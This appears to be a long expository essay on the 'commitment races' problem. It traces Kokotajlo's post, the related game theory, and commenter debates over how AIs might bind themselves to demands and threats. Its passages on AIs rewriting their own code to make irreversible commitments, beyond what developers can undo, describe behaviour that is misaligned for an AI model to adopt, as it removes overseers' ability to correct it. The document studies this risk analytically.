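Suppose two AIs, X and Y, can split 10 units of something but get nothing if they fail to agree. If Y learns that X has bound itself to accept no less than 9.9, Y takes the remaining 0.1, because that is better than nothing. If X learns the same about Y before binding itself, X takes the 0.1. Kokotajlo gave this as one of several cases in which the first mover wins, along with Chicken and extortion. In extortion, the victim can win by committing to refuse before the threat arrives, as Schelling pointed out in 1956.

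Y goes second if it learns of X's demand before binding itself, even if Y is a thousand years older than X. Y can learn of the demand without receiving any message, by working out what an AI like X would commit to. Kokotajlo wrote that a consequentialist's choices at any time on its own timeline are "cravenly submissive" to the commitments it has learned about by then.

This is close to what Demski had called logical time the year before, but Kokotajlo gave each agent its own timeline, which makes the crash easier to understand. With a single clock, one of the two AIs would have to commit before the other, unless they did so at the same moment. With separate timelines, both can be first, because each only has to bind itself before it learns what the other has done, even if the two commitments are centuries apart.

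Going updateless is an extreme case of early commitment. It settles how an AI will act in every situation covered by its beliefs at that moment, not just in one dealing with one other agent, as when an AI binds itself to accept no less than 9.9 from X. Demski's policy selection had left open how long an agent should think before going updateless. According to Kokotajlo, the pressure to do it early is greatest in acausal bargaining, because many other agents are observing the AI's thoughts and acting on them. The AI can't bluff, and every further thought may reveal another agent's commitment that it then has to submit to.

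### Does moving first pay in repeated dealings?

Kokotajlo claimed that the first to commit can win even in repeated games where reputation matters a good deal, "as the folk theorem shows". This is one of the weakest points in the post. The folk theorem is about endlessly repeated games. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them at least the payoff the others can't prevent them from getting. They do so through punishments such as grim trigger, in which a player punishes a single offence for ever.

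In repeated Chicken, for example, Anna and Ben could both swerve every time, they could take turns winning, Ben could always yield, or Anna could always yield. All four patterns are stable if both drivers expect punishment for departing from them. The theorem therefore shows that Anna's favourite pattern is possible, but it gives no reason to expect that pattern over the others, and it doesn't depend on anyone moving first.

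Dai asked in the comments how the folk theorem supported the claim. Kokotajlo answered that he had meant it only as an intuition, not as proof of anything. If both players start out assuming that player 1 will punish player 2 forever for departing from the arrangement player 1 prefers, player 1 gets that arrangement. Player 1 can create this shared assumption by making a credible commitment earlier in logical time. This is reasonable, but it assumes that player 2 will take the commitment as given, which the folk theorem was supposed to help establish.

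A theorem in Levine and Fudenberg's *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989) suits Kokotajlo's purpose better. It concerns a long-lived player and the strategy that player would most like to be committed to. If there is any chance, however small, that the player really is committed to that strategy, then a patient enough player can expect to do almost as well in every equilibrium as if the commitment were certain.

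Wolitzky (2024) explains the proof in *Lecture 9*, slides for a game theory course at MIT, and it is easy to apply to Chicken. Suppose Anna drives down the same road every day and each time meets a new driver who knows what happened on all the earlier days. At the start, everyone thinks there is a one in a million chance that Anna is a driver who never swerves. With the payoffs used earlier in this history, the other driver swerves if he thinks the chance of her driving straight is above one in ten, so if he doesn't swerve, he must think it is one in ten or less. When she then drives straight, anyone who saw it has to raise the probability that she never swerves by a factor of at least ten. That can happen at most six times, because six tenfold increases bring one in a million up to certainty. So if Anna always drives straight, she crashes at most six times. She loses at most 60 points in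 these crashes and wins them back at one point a day.

Here reputation works the opposite way from the schoolboy's case. Kokotajlo treated it as what keeps a consequentialist from giving in, but it also helps the agent making the demands. This supports his claim about repeated games, at least when one patient agent deals with many short-lived ones.

Two powerful AIs would more likely be equally patient, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. Wolitzky points out that when two long-lived players both try to build a reputation, the commitments they would like usually conflict. A natural guess is that they fight a war of attrition until one admits to not being committed and gives in, but he adds that such games are subtle and that theorists don't understand them well. A war of attrition ends because at least one side was only pretending to be committed, so if both AIs have really changed their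 code, neither can give in and the war continues.

### A war over fairness

In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two AIs are trying to protect themselves. Each thinks briefly about game theory and commitment races, then rewrites itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. But they have slightly different ideas about what counts as bullying. Perhaps one thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its limit. Many years later they meet, learn about each other, and are locked into all-out war.

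Each of these solutions is a rule for dividing the gains from a deal. Kokotajlo gave no numbers, but a small example shows how the war comes about. X and Y can make a deal that gives X a gain of *x* and Y a gain of *y*. The gains can total at most 10, and Y can gain at most 6. If they don't agree, both get nothing.

Rachmilevitch defines both rules in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed subtracting from each side's payoff what it would get without a deal, then choosing the deal with the highest product of the two gains. Here both would get nothing without a deal, so the rule is to maximise *x* times *y*. If X and Y share out all 10 units, *y* is 10 − *x*, and the product *x*(10 − *x*) is highest at *x* = 5, where it is 25. This is within Y's limit of 6 units, so the Nash solution is (5, 5).

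Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule. It starts from the most each side could get if the other got no more than it would without a deal, which is 10 for X and 6 for Y. The solution is the largest pair of gains in the same proportion, so *y* = 0.6*x*. Since *x* + *y* = 10, 1.6*x* = 10. X therefore gets 6.25 and Y gets 3.75, which is 62.5 per cent of the most each could get.

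Both rules treat the two sides alike when their positions are the same, never choose a deal if another would be better for both, and don't depend on the units in which anyone measures a gain. They differ over what should happen when the possible deals change. Suppose Y could at first have used all 10 units. Both rules would choose (5, 5), because the situation would be symmetrical. Now suppose Y can get no more than 6. Nash held that removing options that weren't chosen should make no difference, so his rule still chooses (5, 5). Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, Y's share falls because the most it could hope for has fallen from 10 to 6.

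Nash's rule may look more sensible here, but Kalai and Smorodinsky noticed that it can behave strangely when new deals become available. Suppose the best available deals lie on a line from (0, 20) to (15, 15) and another from there to (20, 0). Both rules choose (15, 15). Now suppose new opportunities arise, and the best deals lie on a single line from (0, 20) to (20, 14). Whatever X gets, Y could now get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash rule cuts Y's gain from 15 to 14, because (20, 14) has the highest product, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule raises it to about 15.4. An AI could reasonably settle on either rule after some thought.

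In the case with 10 units, suppose X has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and holds out for 6.25, while Y has committed to the Nash rule and holds out for 5. Their demands add up to 11.25, more than the 10 units available. X's rule gives Y 3.75, so X regards Y's demand for 5 as bullying. Y's rule gives X 5, so Y regards X's demand for 6.25 as bullying too. Neither can accept less, so both get nothing. The AIs in Kokotajlo's example also punish each other, so they would end up worse off than if they had got nothing.

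The table gives the result for each combination of rules, with X's gain first.

| | Y holds out for its Nash share, 5 | Y holds out for its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, 3.75 |
|---|---|---|
| **X holds out for its Nash share, 5** | 5, 5 | Both are satisfied, with 1.25 left to divide |
| **X holds out for its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, 6.25** | 0, 0 | 6.25, 3.75 |

The AIs go to war only if each has the rule that happens to favour it. An AI that knew its bargaining position in advance would have a reason to choose that rule. Kokotajlo's AIs probably don't know theirs, because they bind themselves long before they meet. If each picked one of the two rules at random, they would clash in this situation one time in four. They could also make many deals with others without discovering that anyone uses a different rule, because the two rules give the same answer in symmetrical cases and whenever the best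 deals lie on a single straight line between one side's best outcome and the other's.

Rachmilevitch studies a requirement that would have prevented this war: each side should get at least the smaller of its shares under the two rules. X would then insist on only 5 and Y on only 3.75, leaving 1.25 to negotiate over. But to adopt this requirement, an AI has to know which rules the others might be using. Economists have proposed several others, and an AI that binds itself after thinking only briefly may never have considered the one it later encounters.

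An ordinary consequentialist in Y's position would have accepted 3.75, and one in X's position would have accepted 5. These AIs go to war because both have made themselves unwilling to back down. The example is more troubling than two drivers throwing out their steering wheels because neither AI wanted to exploit the other, whereas each driver is trying to win at the other's expense.

### Going updateless too early

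The post contains no comparable example for updateless agents, although Kokotajlo called this kind of commitment race particularly important. He said he had resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea a few years earlier, and was now glad he hadn't been able to commit to anything. When Dai asked what would have happened, Kokotajlo said he had no clear example in mind, only a nervous feeling.

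He did sketch how things might go wrong. If an agent believes, when it goes updateless, that some cowardly agent will simulate it and give in to its demands, it will make demands and punish cowards that don't obey. It will also be a coward, because it will give in to any demands it believed at that point that others had already committed to. He said he had no very clear example of how this might lead to disaster but intended to work one out.

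A simple one uses the 10 units again, this time without the limit on Y. Suppose X and Y each go updateless early on, knowing nothing in particular about each other. Each considers insisting on 9 or insisting on 5. It thinks there is a chance *p* that the other will look at its policy and accept whatever is left. Otherwise, it expects the other to insist on 5. Insisting on 9 is then worth 9*p* on average, and insisting on 5 is worth 5 either way. So each AI insists on 9 if it thinks *p* is above five ninths, or about 56 per cent. If both think so, their demands add up to 18 and they get nothing.

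When they meet, each learns that the other isn't going to adapt. An AI that updated and hadn't bound itself would settle for 1. An updateless AI sticks to the policy that looked best before it learned this. It could have chosen a policy with an exception for stubborn opponents, but if it expected others to read its policy, it would have expected them to become stubborn to benefit from the exception.

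Both AIs in this example have poor beliefs, since they can't both be right that the other will probably adapt. An AI that expected to meet others much like itself would choose a lower *p* and insist on 5. The danger therefore depends on how little an AI knows when it goes updateless. Kokotajlo argued that it has a reason to do so early, but didn't estimate how early or how bad its beliefs would be.

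### Objections and replies

Kokotajlo answered three objections in the post. One was that AIs surely wouldn't be so stupid, since even a human can see the bad outcome coming and think of better commitments. He replied that AIs would weigh the benefit of thinking longer against the benefit of influencing others who might be learning about them, and that the second would make them commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. At that point, they might be less smart than people, at least in some ways that mattered. Even if they were wiser than people, they might make mistakes nobody had anticipated.

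He compared this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to take most of a growing pot or to pass. Suppose the pot starts at $4 and doubles with each pass. Whoever takes it gets three quarters, and the other player gets the rest. There are four turns, and if nobody has taken the pot by the end, each player gets $16. On the last turn, a player does better by taking $24 than by passing for $16. The other player expects this, so on the third turn she takes $12 instead of waiting for $8. By the same reasoning, each player does better by taking the pot on the second turn and the first. The players get $3 and $1, when they could have had $16 each.

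The comparison shows well how each agent's interest in acting early can ruin both. But the prediction that players take the pot immediately can fail if they are even slightly unsure about each other. Wolitzky mentions a result that if there is a small chance that each player is committed to always passing, then in a long enough game it is rational to pass until the last few turns. AIs in a commitment race might suspect others of being patient, but they might equally suspect them of having already committed to a demand, which would not have the same effect.

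A second objection was that threats, submission and costly fights are rather rare in human society today, so perhaps they will be rare among AGIs. Kokotajlo gave five replies, and four of them rest on differences between AIs and people:

- AGIs could make devastating commitments, such as grim trigger, far more easily, by altering their code. Inigo Montoya, the swordsman in *The Princess Bride* who devotes his life to revenge, is fictional, and even he needed the murder of his father to bring about such a commitment.
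- AGIs could make their commitments credible far more easily, especially if others can simulate them.
- Some AGIs would be harder to retaliate against than people are, so they would have less to lose by making threats.
- Reputation might restrain AGIs less. Their threats could be worse, and they might not believe that there is a population of other powerful agents that would bully them if they showed weakness.

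The remaining reply was that people do make brutal threats and get into costly fights, especially under anarchy, and that an AGI ought to be less prone to this than people are, even if AGIs were no better than people at binding themselves to commitments.

The reply about altering code is the most important, since it removes the limit that Schelling had found remarkable in people and nations. But it assumes that the AI controls its own code and can't change it back. If developers can overwrite the code, or the AI can still rewrite it, others have less reason to believe that the AI is bound. The reply about credibility raises Tim Freeman's old question of how one AI could prove its source code to another, unless the other AI can work out the code itself.

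The claim about reputation fits badly with another part of the post. In acausal bargaining, Kokotajlo imagined many agents watching an AI's thoughts and acting on what they see. Such an AI would have a strong reason to become known for refusing threats. He may have had different cases in mind, such as a few AIs on Earth for the reputation claim and many distant civilisations for acausal bargaining. But then the AIs with weak reputation effects would mostly not be the ones under the greatest pressure to commit early.

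Kokotajlo told a story about a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asked readers to imagine how badly this would have gone if she had been physically able to make any commitment credible. The story supports the replies about code and credibility, since the toddler was safe only because she would eventually have to breathe. An AI may have no such safeguard, and Kokotajlo feared that it might commit itself while still immature.

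The last objection was that an AGI that falls for "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for many other silly arguments for doing something before it is too late, and so would be incapable of hurting anyone. Kokotajlo answered that this would be nice but nobody should count on it, and that it might be worth looking for other arguments of this form that could mislead an AI. He could have added that an agent doesn't have to be gullible to accept the argument for committing early. In the game of Chicken with Anna and Ben, throwing out the steering wheel is the better choice for Anna if she thinks there is less than a one in ten chance that Ben has already done so. An AI that rejected every silly argument could make this calculation correctly and still crash.

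Kokotajlo said he wasn't claiming that disastrous commitments were the default outcome, and he wasn't certain the problem was a big one. But he thought the stakes justified far more work on it than anyone had done. He added that he wouldn't be surprised if "solving bargaining" turned out to be more important than giving AIs the right values, especially if acausal trade was real.

### Where the idea came from

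Kokotajlo set out to "generalize and articulate" a problem that he said people had been thinking about since at least 2016. Dai, who has the best claim to have started the discussion, then reported in the comments that he had found related discussions from 2009. He called them mostly highly confused, but they reminded him that a TDT agent can't always choose to use less computing power, because its opponents may be making the same choice. He thought this might offer a way to avoid a race to think as little as possible. Kokotajlo thanked him and added "2009 in fact!" to the post.

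Kokotajlo ended the post by thanking Demski, Dai, John Wentworth and Romeo Stevens for helpful conversations. Pace's collection also has posts by Demski, Wentworth and Stevens, so some of these conversations probably took place at the summer programme. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which lists *The Commitment Races problem* among its research, cites it with the date 1 August 2019, but this is probably a placeholder for the month.

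Much of the argument was old by 2019. Schelling and Parfit had described the advantage of committing early, and Schelling had also described the danger that both sides do so at once. The 2009 exchange had already replaced clock time with logical order, and Dai's 2016 comment had described the pressure to think less.

Kokotajlo brought these points together under one name, so that a driver throwing out a steering wheel and an AI going updateless became examples of the same problem. He also traced the race to a single trait, disregard for history, which makes an agent both a bully and a coward. Two identical agents are therefore enough to start a race, whereas in earlier accounts the threatener and the victim usually had different characters or followed different decision theories. The war over bargaining solutions also seems to be new. Writers in 2009 had discussed when to refuse a threat,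 but not what happens if two agents both refuse threats and disagree about what counts as one.

Early responses mostly took up the simpler part of the post. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised it in his *Alignment Newsletter* in September 2019 (reproduced on GreaterWrong). He described a driver in Chicken who rips out the steering wheel, and explained that agents have an incentive to commit quickly, that this competes with the incentive to think carefully, and that the outcome may be arbitrarily bad. He did not mention consequentialists, logical order or updatelessness, and almost all of his summary could have come from Schelling.

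Kokotajlo became more worried. He added a note to the post saying that it had stood the test of time so far. In another note, he wrote that as of September 2020 he thought the problem was one of the most important things to think about. He didn't mention any new argument or result behind the change in either note. He told a commenter that his estimate of the problem's importance had only increased over the past year, but that he hadn't done much to make intellectual progress on it.

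## The dispute over whether only foolish agents race

Commenters on *The Commitment Races problem* argued for years, and their discussion grew far longer than the post. Much of it was about whether a sensible agent would get into a commitment race. Some readers thought that such an agent could refuse to look at other agents' commitments, and others thought that a strong enough agent had no need to care about them. Yudkowsky argued that races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to a commitment, and he described how a better agent would respond.

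### Refusing to look

One commenter objected that Kokotajlo had ignored communication. Anna gains nothing by throwing out her steering wheel unless Ben learns of it, so Ben can defeat the move by wearing a blindfold. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. In the same way, an AI gains nothing by making itself updateless if the others have committed not to check whether it has. Schelling noted in 1956 that a bargainer who can't receive messages has this advantage.

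The commenter then improved on the blindfold by adding a laser scanner that beeps if the other car swerves. If both drivers have one, they are playing ordinary Chicken again, except that neither can gain by throwing out a steering wheel.

Kokotajlo asked why a driver would want the scanner. Suppose Ben wears a blindfold, has no scanner, and drives straight. Anna's scanner stays silent, so she knows that he isn't swerving and has to swerve herself. Both drivers might therefore leave their scanners at home, each expecting the other to bring one, and crash.

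If two drivers with scanners both swerve, the payoffs used earlier give the same result as for throwing out a steering wheel. Ben does better without the scanner if he thinks there is less than a one in ten chance that Anna has left hers at home and is driving straight.

The commenter replied that a blindfold stops a driver from learning things but still lets him swerve. A driver who leaves his scanner behind has to act on what he already believed, and this influences the other driver only if she knows he did so. This is true, but Ben can then gain by letting Anna know that he can't see her, and he has to do it before she does the same to him.

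The commenter thought the objection was even stronger if the agents never meet and can only predict each other. Either could refuse to simulate the other, so the game would take place only if both expected to gain from it. Kokotajlo answered that if Y refuses to simulate X, X can still simulate Y and see that it has refused. Y has then in effect committed itself to act on its prior beliefs, in the hope that X will notice and adapt, and it has the usual reason to make this commitment early.

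A Less Wrong post of 12 April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, applied the same idea to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Its author argued that an AI can easily resist acausal influence by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Four days later the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and defended the proposal only as a way to keep a small overlap between two sides' commitments from growing into a disaster. Overlaps are to be expected, since two AIs that don't simulate each other can still each commit to demanding $6 of the same $10.

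Another reader doubted that anyone could be sure a commitment was binding. A driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel but rely on a friend to fit a new one at the last moment. Reading an AI's code might not settle the question either, because every game is part of a larger situation that includes allies and reputations. This objection weakens Kokotajlo's claim that AIs could easily make their commitments credible. It gives less reason to expect that crashes would be avoided, since an AI may be bound by a commitment that nobody believes.

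### Power and knowledge

A different commenter mostly agreed with the post but doubted that the problem mattered much, because raw power, including intelligence, counts for more than a strong bargaining position. Even a perfectly skilled blackmailer can extract only concessions that matter less to the victim than the worst harm it can inflict, because the victim would rather suffer that harm than give up more. If the victim has 100 and the blackmailer can destroy at most 5, the blackmailer gets less than 5. A much stronger agent can do more harm, but it can get most of what it wants without the victim's help. Blackmail would therefore matter only between agents of similar strength, or if destroying things were much easier than creating them, and the commenter thought both unlikely. The main exception was acausal trade between universes, which the commenter doubted was real, though the commenter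 admitted having no strong argument against it.

Kokotajlo agreed that raw power is generally more useful, and that on Earth one AI might become so dominant that bargaining hardly mattered. But he argued that agents able to make commitments might still make them, and would be under pressure to do so while they were relatively stupid.

The objection's step about destruction is probably the doubtful one. In Wei Dai's example of the alien AI, a war would leave both sides with nothing. *X* is then everything the victim has, so the alien can demand 99 per cent of it. Nuclear weapons already let a poor state threaten a much richer one with losses that the poor state could never inflict by competing.

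Someone else argued that agents able to bind themselves would be far more reluctant to do so than people are, because a truly binding commitment gives up options for good, while people can break an oath with some damage to their reputation. The agents best at predicting the consequences of a commitment would lose the least by making it, so knowledge and understanding would decide the race, and more powerful agents would usually win.

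Kokotajlo replied that he had already allowed for the cost of acting too soon. He agreed that the race was partly a race for knowledge, but not that knowing more means having more power. An ignorant agent can get its way by committing to a plan, and to war if anyone resists, when its opponent is a coward who knows it well enough to foresee this.

The commenter who had stressed raw power also questioned whether an updateless agent needs to commit early. Such an agent could wait until somebody threatens it, then ask what it would have committed to if it had considered the situation in advance with the intelligence it has now, and do that. The commenter pictured the agent's life as a tree that branches wherever an observation or decision could have gone differently. Planning for the whole tree is too much work, so the agent works out only what the best plan would have required on the branch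 it is on.

Kokotajlo replied that it is hard to decide what "the intelligence it has now" includes. An agent's present intelligence comes partly from what it has learned since the earlier choice, such as the fact that threats of this kind are common. If it keeps too much of this knowledge when imagining that choice, it will conclude that it would have committed to giving in, and bullies will exploit it. If it keeps too little, it will do things that look stupid in hindsight. He had heard of several ways to draw the line and recalled that each had failed in its own way. This is the problem Demski had with policy selection, since an agent that chooses its policy late and reconstructs an earlier point of view still has to decide how early that point of view should be.

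### Accepting five times in six

Yudkowsky's objection went further. He argued that commitment races occur only between agents who will "in some sense, act like idiots" when they face someone who seems committed. His example was the Ultimatum Game, which he had already discussed at length in *Ultimatum Game* (2016). In this game, an experimenter puts up $10 for two people who will play only once. The Proposer offers a split. If the Responder accepts, both get their shares. Otherwise, both get nothing.

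A Responder that follows CDT will accept $1 because it is better than nothing, so the Proposer can keep $9. But if the Responder can first visibly rewrite itself to reject any offer below $9, a CDT Proposer has to give it $9. According to the Arbital article, if both sides can rewrite themselves, the result seems to be "precommitment warfare", in which neither has an obvious advantage or an obvious way to commit logically first.

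In the thread, Yudkowsky said he thinks $5 each is fair. If somebody demanded $6 and left him $4, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. At exactly 5/6, the demander would average $6 × 5/6 = $5, the same as by asking for $5, so a slightly lower probability makes demanding $6 slightly worse. The same rule works for any demand *d* above $5 if he accepts with a probability just under 5/*d*.

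Refusing also costs the responder money. When someone demands $6, he averages 4 × 5/6 = $3.33, 67 cents less than if he always accepted. The table gives the figures for larger demands. The acceptance probabilities and the responder's averages are upper limits, since he accepts slightly less often.

| Demand | Chance that he accepts | His average | His average if he always accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
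| $6 | 83% | $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 71% | $2.14 | $3 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $1.25 | $2 |
| $9 | 56% | $0.56 | $1 |

The demander averages just under $5 in every row. The chance of acceptance depends only on the size of the demand, so the demander gains nothing by committing earlier or more firmly. An agent that committed a thousand years ago to demanding $6 does slightly worse than one that has just arrived and asks for $5. If others know about the policy and respond sensibly, nobody demands $6 and the responder never loses money by refusing.

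The Arbital article gave a reason for not always refusing unfair offers. The Responder may think $5 is fair because it is the Shapley value, a standard rule that pays each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the parties could join. The first of two players to join adds nothing and the second adds $10, so each gets $5. But the Proposer may use a slightly different rule. If both refused anything below their own idea of a fair share, a one-cent difference would leave them both with nothing. Under the probabilistic policy, the Responder refuses a demand for $5.01 only about once in 500 times.

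The policy would greatly change the outcome of Kokotajlo's war over bargaining solutions. In the 10-unit example, X holds out for 6.25 and Y thinks X's fair share is 5. Y would accept X's demand nearly 80 per cent of the time, so X would average just under 5 and Y just under 3, whereas in the war both got nothing or worse.

Yudkowsky also rejected the punishment in Kokotajlo's example. He said that he was not locked into warfare with things that demand $6 instead of $5, and that he does not try to "invert their utility function", meaning to work out what they would most hate so that he can threaten them with it. He guessed that dath ilan, the wise society in his fiction, would teach its children to destroy agents that make such threats, but not to threaten them the same way in return. His responder only walks away from the deal, so the worst outcome between two such agents in this game is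 that both get nothing.

He had a more general reason for doubting that races were inevitable. He said he had invented TDT because he didn't believe that two perfectly rational superintelligences with common knowledge about each other would have to defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He suspected they would find a way out, so he looked for one. He recommended being equally suspicious of the idea that whoever moves logically first must walk away with $9, especially if the reasoning ends with the computationally weaker agent winning. He had refused to accept that conclusion about TDT in 2009.

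### What early AIs will be like

Kokotajlo agreed with nearly all of this. He had said that commitment races happen between consequentialists, in his narrow sense, and an agent that turns down $4 because $6 is too much for the other side to ask isn't one. He expected agents worthy of being called rational to handle such cases safely, but he was not yet confident that the AIs people build will be like that. An expert asked for a theory of rationality today will probably offer CDT, its rival evidential decision theory (EDT), or the game theorist's rule of giving the best response to what the others do. An agent that follows EDT chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but Kokotajlo told another commenter that it would still give in to a threatener who was certain to carry out the threat.

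Developers might build one of these theories into an AI, or a young AI might pick one up from its surroundings, as people do. Best-responding also works well for a lone agent and in many situations with several agents. So an AI might not have learned anything better by the time it can modify itself, and by then it might already be thinking about commitment races and trapped in their logic.

Even a small share of such agents can make greedy demands profitable, because Yudkowsky's responder leaves a greedy demander only slightly worse off. If the responder accepts a demand for $9 with a probability of 54 per cent, the demander averages $4.86, which is 14 cents less than the $5 a fair demand would bring. Now suppose the demander can't tell whom it is facing and a share *c* of the population always gives in. Demanding $9 then brings 9*c* + 4.86(1 − *c*) on average, which is more than $5 if *c*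 is above about 3.4 per cent. If everyone else refused outright, *c* would have to be above about 56 per cent. The responder could accept greedy demands less often, but would then lose more deals with agents who honestly disagree about what is fair.

One commenter at first thought that work on rational agents, such as MIRI's, had largely cleared up this problem, but then realised that most people building AI don't use that work. The commenter also knew of groups of people who ended up permanently punishing each other because they were coordinating on slightly different principles. These people had been trying to be rational, and some had drawn on theory like MIRI's. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is the closest the thread comes to an observed case of Kokotajlo's war.

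Wei Dai was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists, even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem off and on since 2009, and he said that he and everyone else who had worked on it seemed to have got stuck at roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to generalise this and make it part of a decision theory, even as informally as he had first described UDT. He worried that readers would conclude that people already knew roughly what an AI should do and only had to make the AI do it.

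As an alternative, he suggested that everyone might try to win commitment races by being as clever as they can, making the best commitments they can think of as quickly as possible while limiting the damage. Or they might do some messy mixture of racing and cooperating.

In the $10 Ultimatum Game, a responder who waits for the demand and then maximises his money accepts an offer of $4. To do better, he has to choose a policy in advance. Accepting $4 five times in six makes sense because demanders will adapt to it, but then accepting nothing below $9 would be even better for him. Yudkowsky's responder rejects that policy as unfair, and the standard of fairness doesn't come from the decision theory. In this game, the symmetry between the players suggests $5. If two AIs have different options, several rules may look equally reasonable, such as the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

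Yudkowsky conceded Dai's main point, agreeing that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve. He had been describing properties he thought a solution must have, which ruled out some naive proposals, but he did not claim he could derive the solution from first principles. The Arbital article had likewise acknowledged that nobody had derived a formal solution in any plausible system.

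### Whose idea of fairness

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Martín Soto criticized Yudkowsky's policy more directly. They argued that it works by giving the other player a reason to be fair, so it depends on that player responding to such reasons. The other player may also have tried to give Yudkowsky a reason to be fair.

Soto asked what happens if a player punishes his opponent according to how far the opponent's idea of fairness is from his own. Suppose Ben makes the demands and Anna responds. Anna thinks $5 each is fair, and accepts a demand for $9 54 per cent of the time. Ben thinks he should get $6. He can read Anna's policy, so he resolves to ask for $6 from anyone who always accepts that, and for $9 from anyone who doesn't. The table gives their average winnings, with Anna's first.

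| | Ben adapts to Anna's policy | Ben punishes standards other than his own |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna treats $5 as fair** | $5.00, $5.00 | $0.54, $4.86 |
| **Anna treats $6 for Ben as fair** | $4.00, $6.00 | $4.00, $6.00 |

Anna does better by adopting Ben's standard if she takes his policy as given, and Ben does better by asking for $5 if he takes hers as given. The punishment costs him only 14 cents and her $4.46, so he loses little by refusing to adapt. Dai and Yudkowsky had reached the same impasse in 2009, in a thought experiment where Omega's AIs and the contestant each tried to make the other adapt.

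For Soto, the fundamental trade-off in bargaining is that an agent can either try to shape its opponent's incentives, expecting the opponent to adapt, or adapt to an opponent that already expects it to. He wasn't convinced that superintelligences would all resolve this trade-off in similar enough ways, because each one's choice would depend on what it believed very early on.

Yudkowsky answered that he didn't expect superintelligences to play a game in which each picks a level of sophistication and whoever picks the higher level gets $9. He expected sufficiently smart agents, once both had reached some minimum level, to play in a way that gives neither an incentive to be more sophisticated than the other. If an opponent was stupid enough to play the game of levels, he would refuse every offer below $9, whatever level it chose.

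Soto accepted that a superintelligence could follow Yudkowsky's policy, and that most of them might conceivably do something close enough to it, but he saw no reason to think this likely. He argued that the principle that a policy shouldn't reward opponents for being more sophisticated is itself a higher-level idea of fairness, which other agents may not share. For example, a young superintelligence might believe that most others are simulating it and will adapt to whatever it does, so it would want to be stubborn. When it meets an agent that follows Yudkowsky's policy, both lose. The agent following Yudkowsky's policy gains nothing from its opponent's loss, and it might have got more from other agents by being aggressive itself.

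The exchange narrowed the disagreement but didn't resolve it. Agents can avoid a commitment race if enough of them respond to a demand based on its size, regardless of how early or firmly the other side committed to it. Even Soto didn't dispute that agents could do this. The participants still disagreed about whether superintelligences will converge on one way of bargaining before any of them commits to a different one.

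The Prisoner's Dilemma, Yudkowsky's example of a problem that rational agents should escape, doesn't settle the dispute. One reply in the thread pointed out that an agent might use its program to insist on an outcome barely better for the other player than mutual defection. With Dai's 2009 payoffs, the program could cooperate with a probability of only 22 per cent and defect otherwise, on condition that the other player always cooperates. The other player would average 1.1 points, just above the 1 point from mutual defection, and the program's owner would average 5.78. Mutual cooperation is an obvious compromise in a symmetrical game, but games in which the players' positions differ often have several outcomes that look fair. Agents that choose their programs before they know about each other also lack the common knowledge that Yudkowsky's argument assumes.

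In August 2023, DiGiovanni set out the case against expecting agents to converge in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. Agents that solve a collective action problem agree on an outcome that is better for all of them, but bargainers may insist on different outcomes of that kind. Each can regret a conflict afterwards and still have been right, by its own lights, to risk it, if its preferences or prior beliefs were extreme enough. He also considered the argument that an agent's past success has shown it the value of sound commitments. He replied that this might teach the agent to keep commitments in general, but gives it no reason to believe that its counterpart reasons so similarly that if one demands more than a fair share, the other will too. DiGiovanni thought that smart agents would probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he found these arguments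 for that conclusion weak and overconfident.

He was also asked, in effect, why people shouldn't leave the problem to smarter AIs. He replied that some of it could wait, but less than one might think. An AI can be very good at solving problems on its own but bad at commitment races, which may be unlike anything it has encountered. People might also build bad commitments into early AIs, he said, for example by training one to follow Yudkowsky's fair policy with no other protection.

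Soto returned to the question in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He agreed that it is usually sensible to expect superintelligences to solve problems that look impossible to people, but he thought commitment races might be an exception. A mathematical problem stays the same while a superintelligence works on it, whereas in a commitment race the other side may have fixed its demand before either side understood the problem, and one side's later thinking can't change that.

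### Kokotajlo's later view

When Kokotajlo replied to Dai, his view had changed in several ways since 2019. He agreed that commitment races are a fundamental challenge to decision theory. He suspected that no simple algorithm in the same family as CDT, EDT and UDT does well among many different agents that learn about each other and modify themselves over a long time. He thought the top 10% of humans, and possibly even the top 90%, might do better than any such algorithm.

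He therefore wanted to consider other kinds of agent. One was a wise and virtuous person, with any remaining faults removed, working in a secure simulated environment with whatever tools they need. Another was an ordinary maximiser of expected value with a nearly absolute rule against letting others exploit it. It would use a classifier to check whether each plan amounted to being exploited. An adversary might find cases that the classifier misses, but Kokotajlo thought this a serious danger only if the adversary was much more intelligent than the agent or could secretly simulate it in detail.

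DiGiovanni objected that this constraint had the same gap as Yudkowsky's policy, since the exploiters might have adopted an equally rigid constraint against compromise. Kokotajlo distinguished being exploited from being hurt. Nobody can exploit a rock, because exploitation means that the exploiter benefits, but people can still smash it. An agent that never gives in can't be exploited by threats, but others might already have committed to hurting anyone who doesn't surrender. DiGiovanni accepted the distinction and stressed that an agent that carries out such a threat isn't obviously stupid, because the commitment looked profitable when the agent made it. But he thought only an agent with extreme values and little to lose was likely to make such a commitment.

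Kokotajlo gave further reasons for hope:

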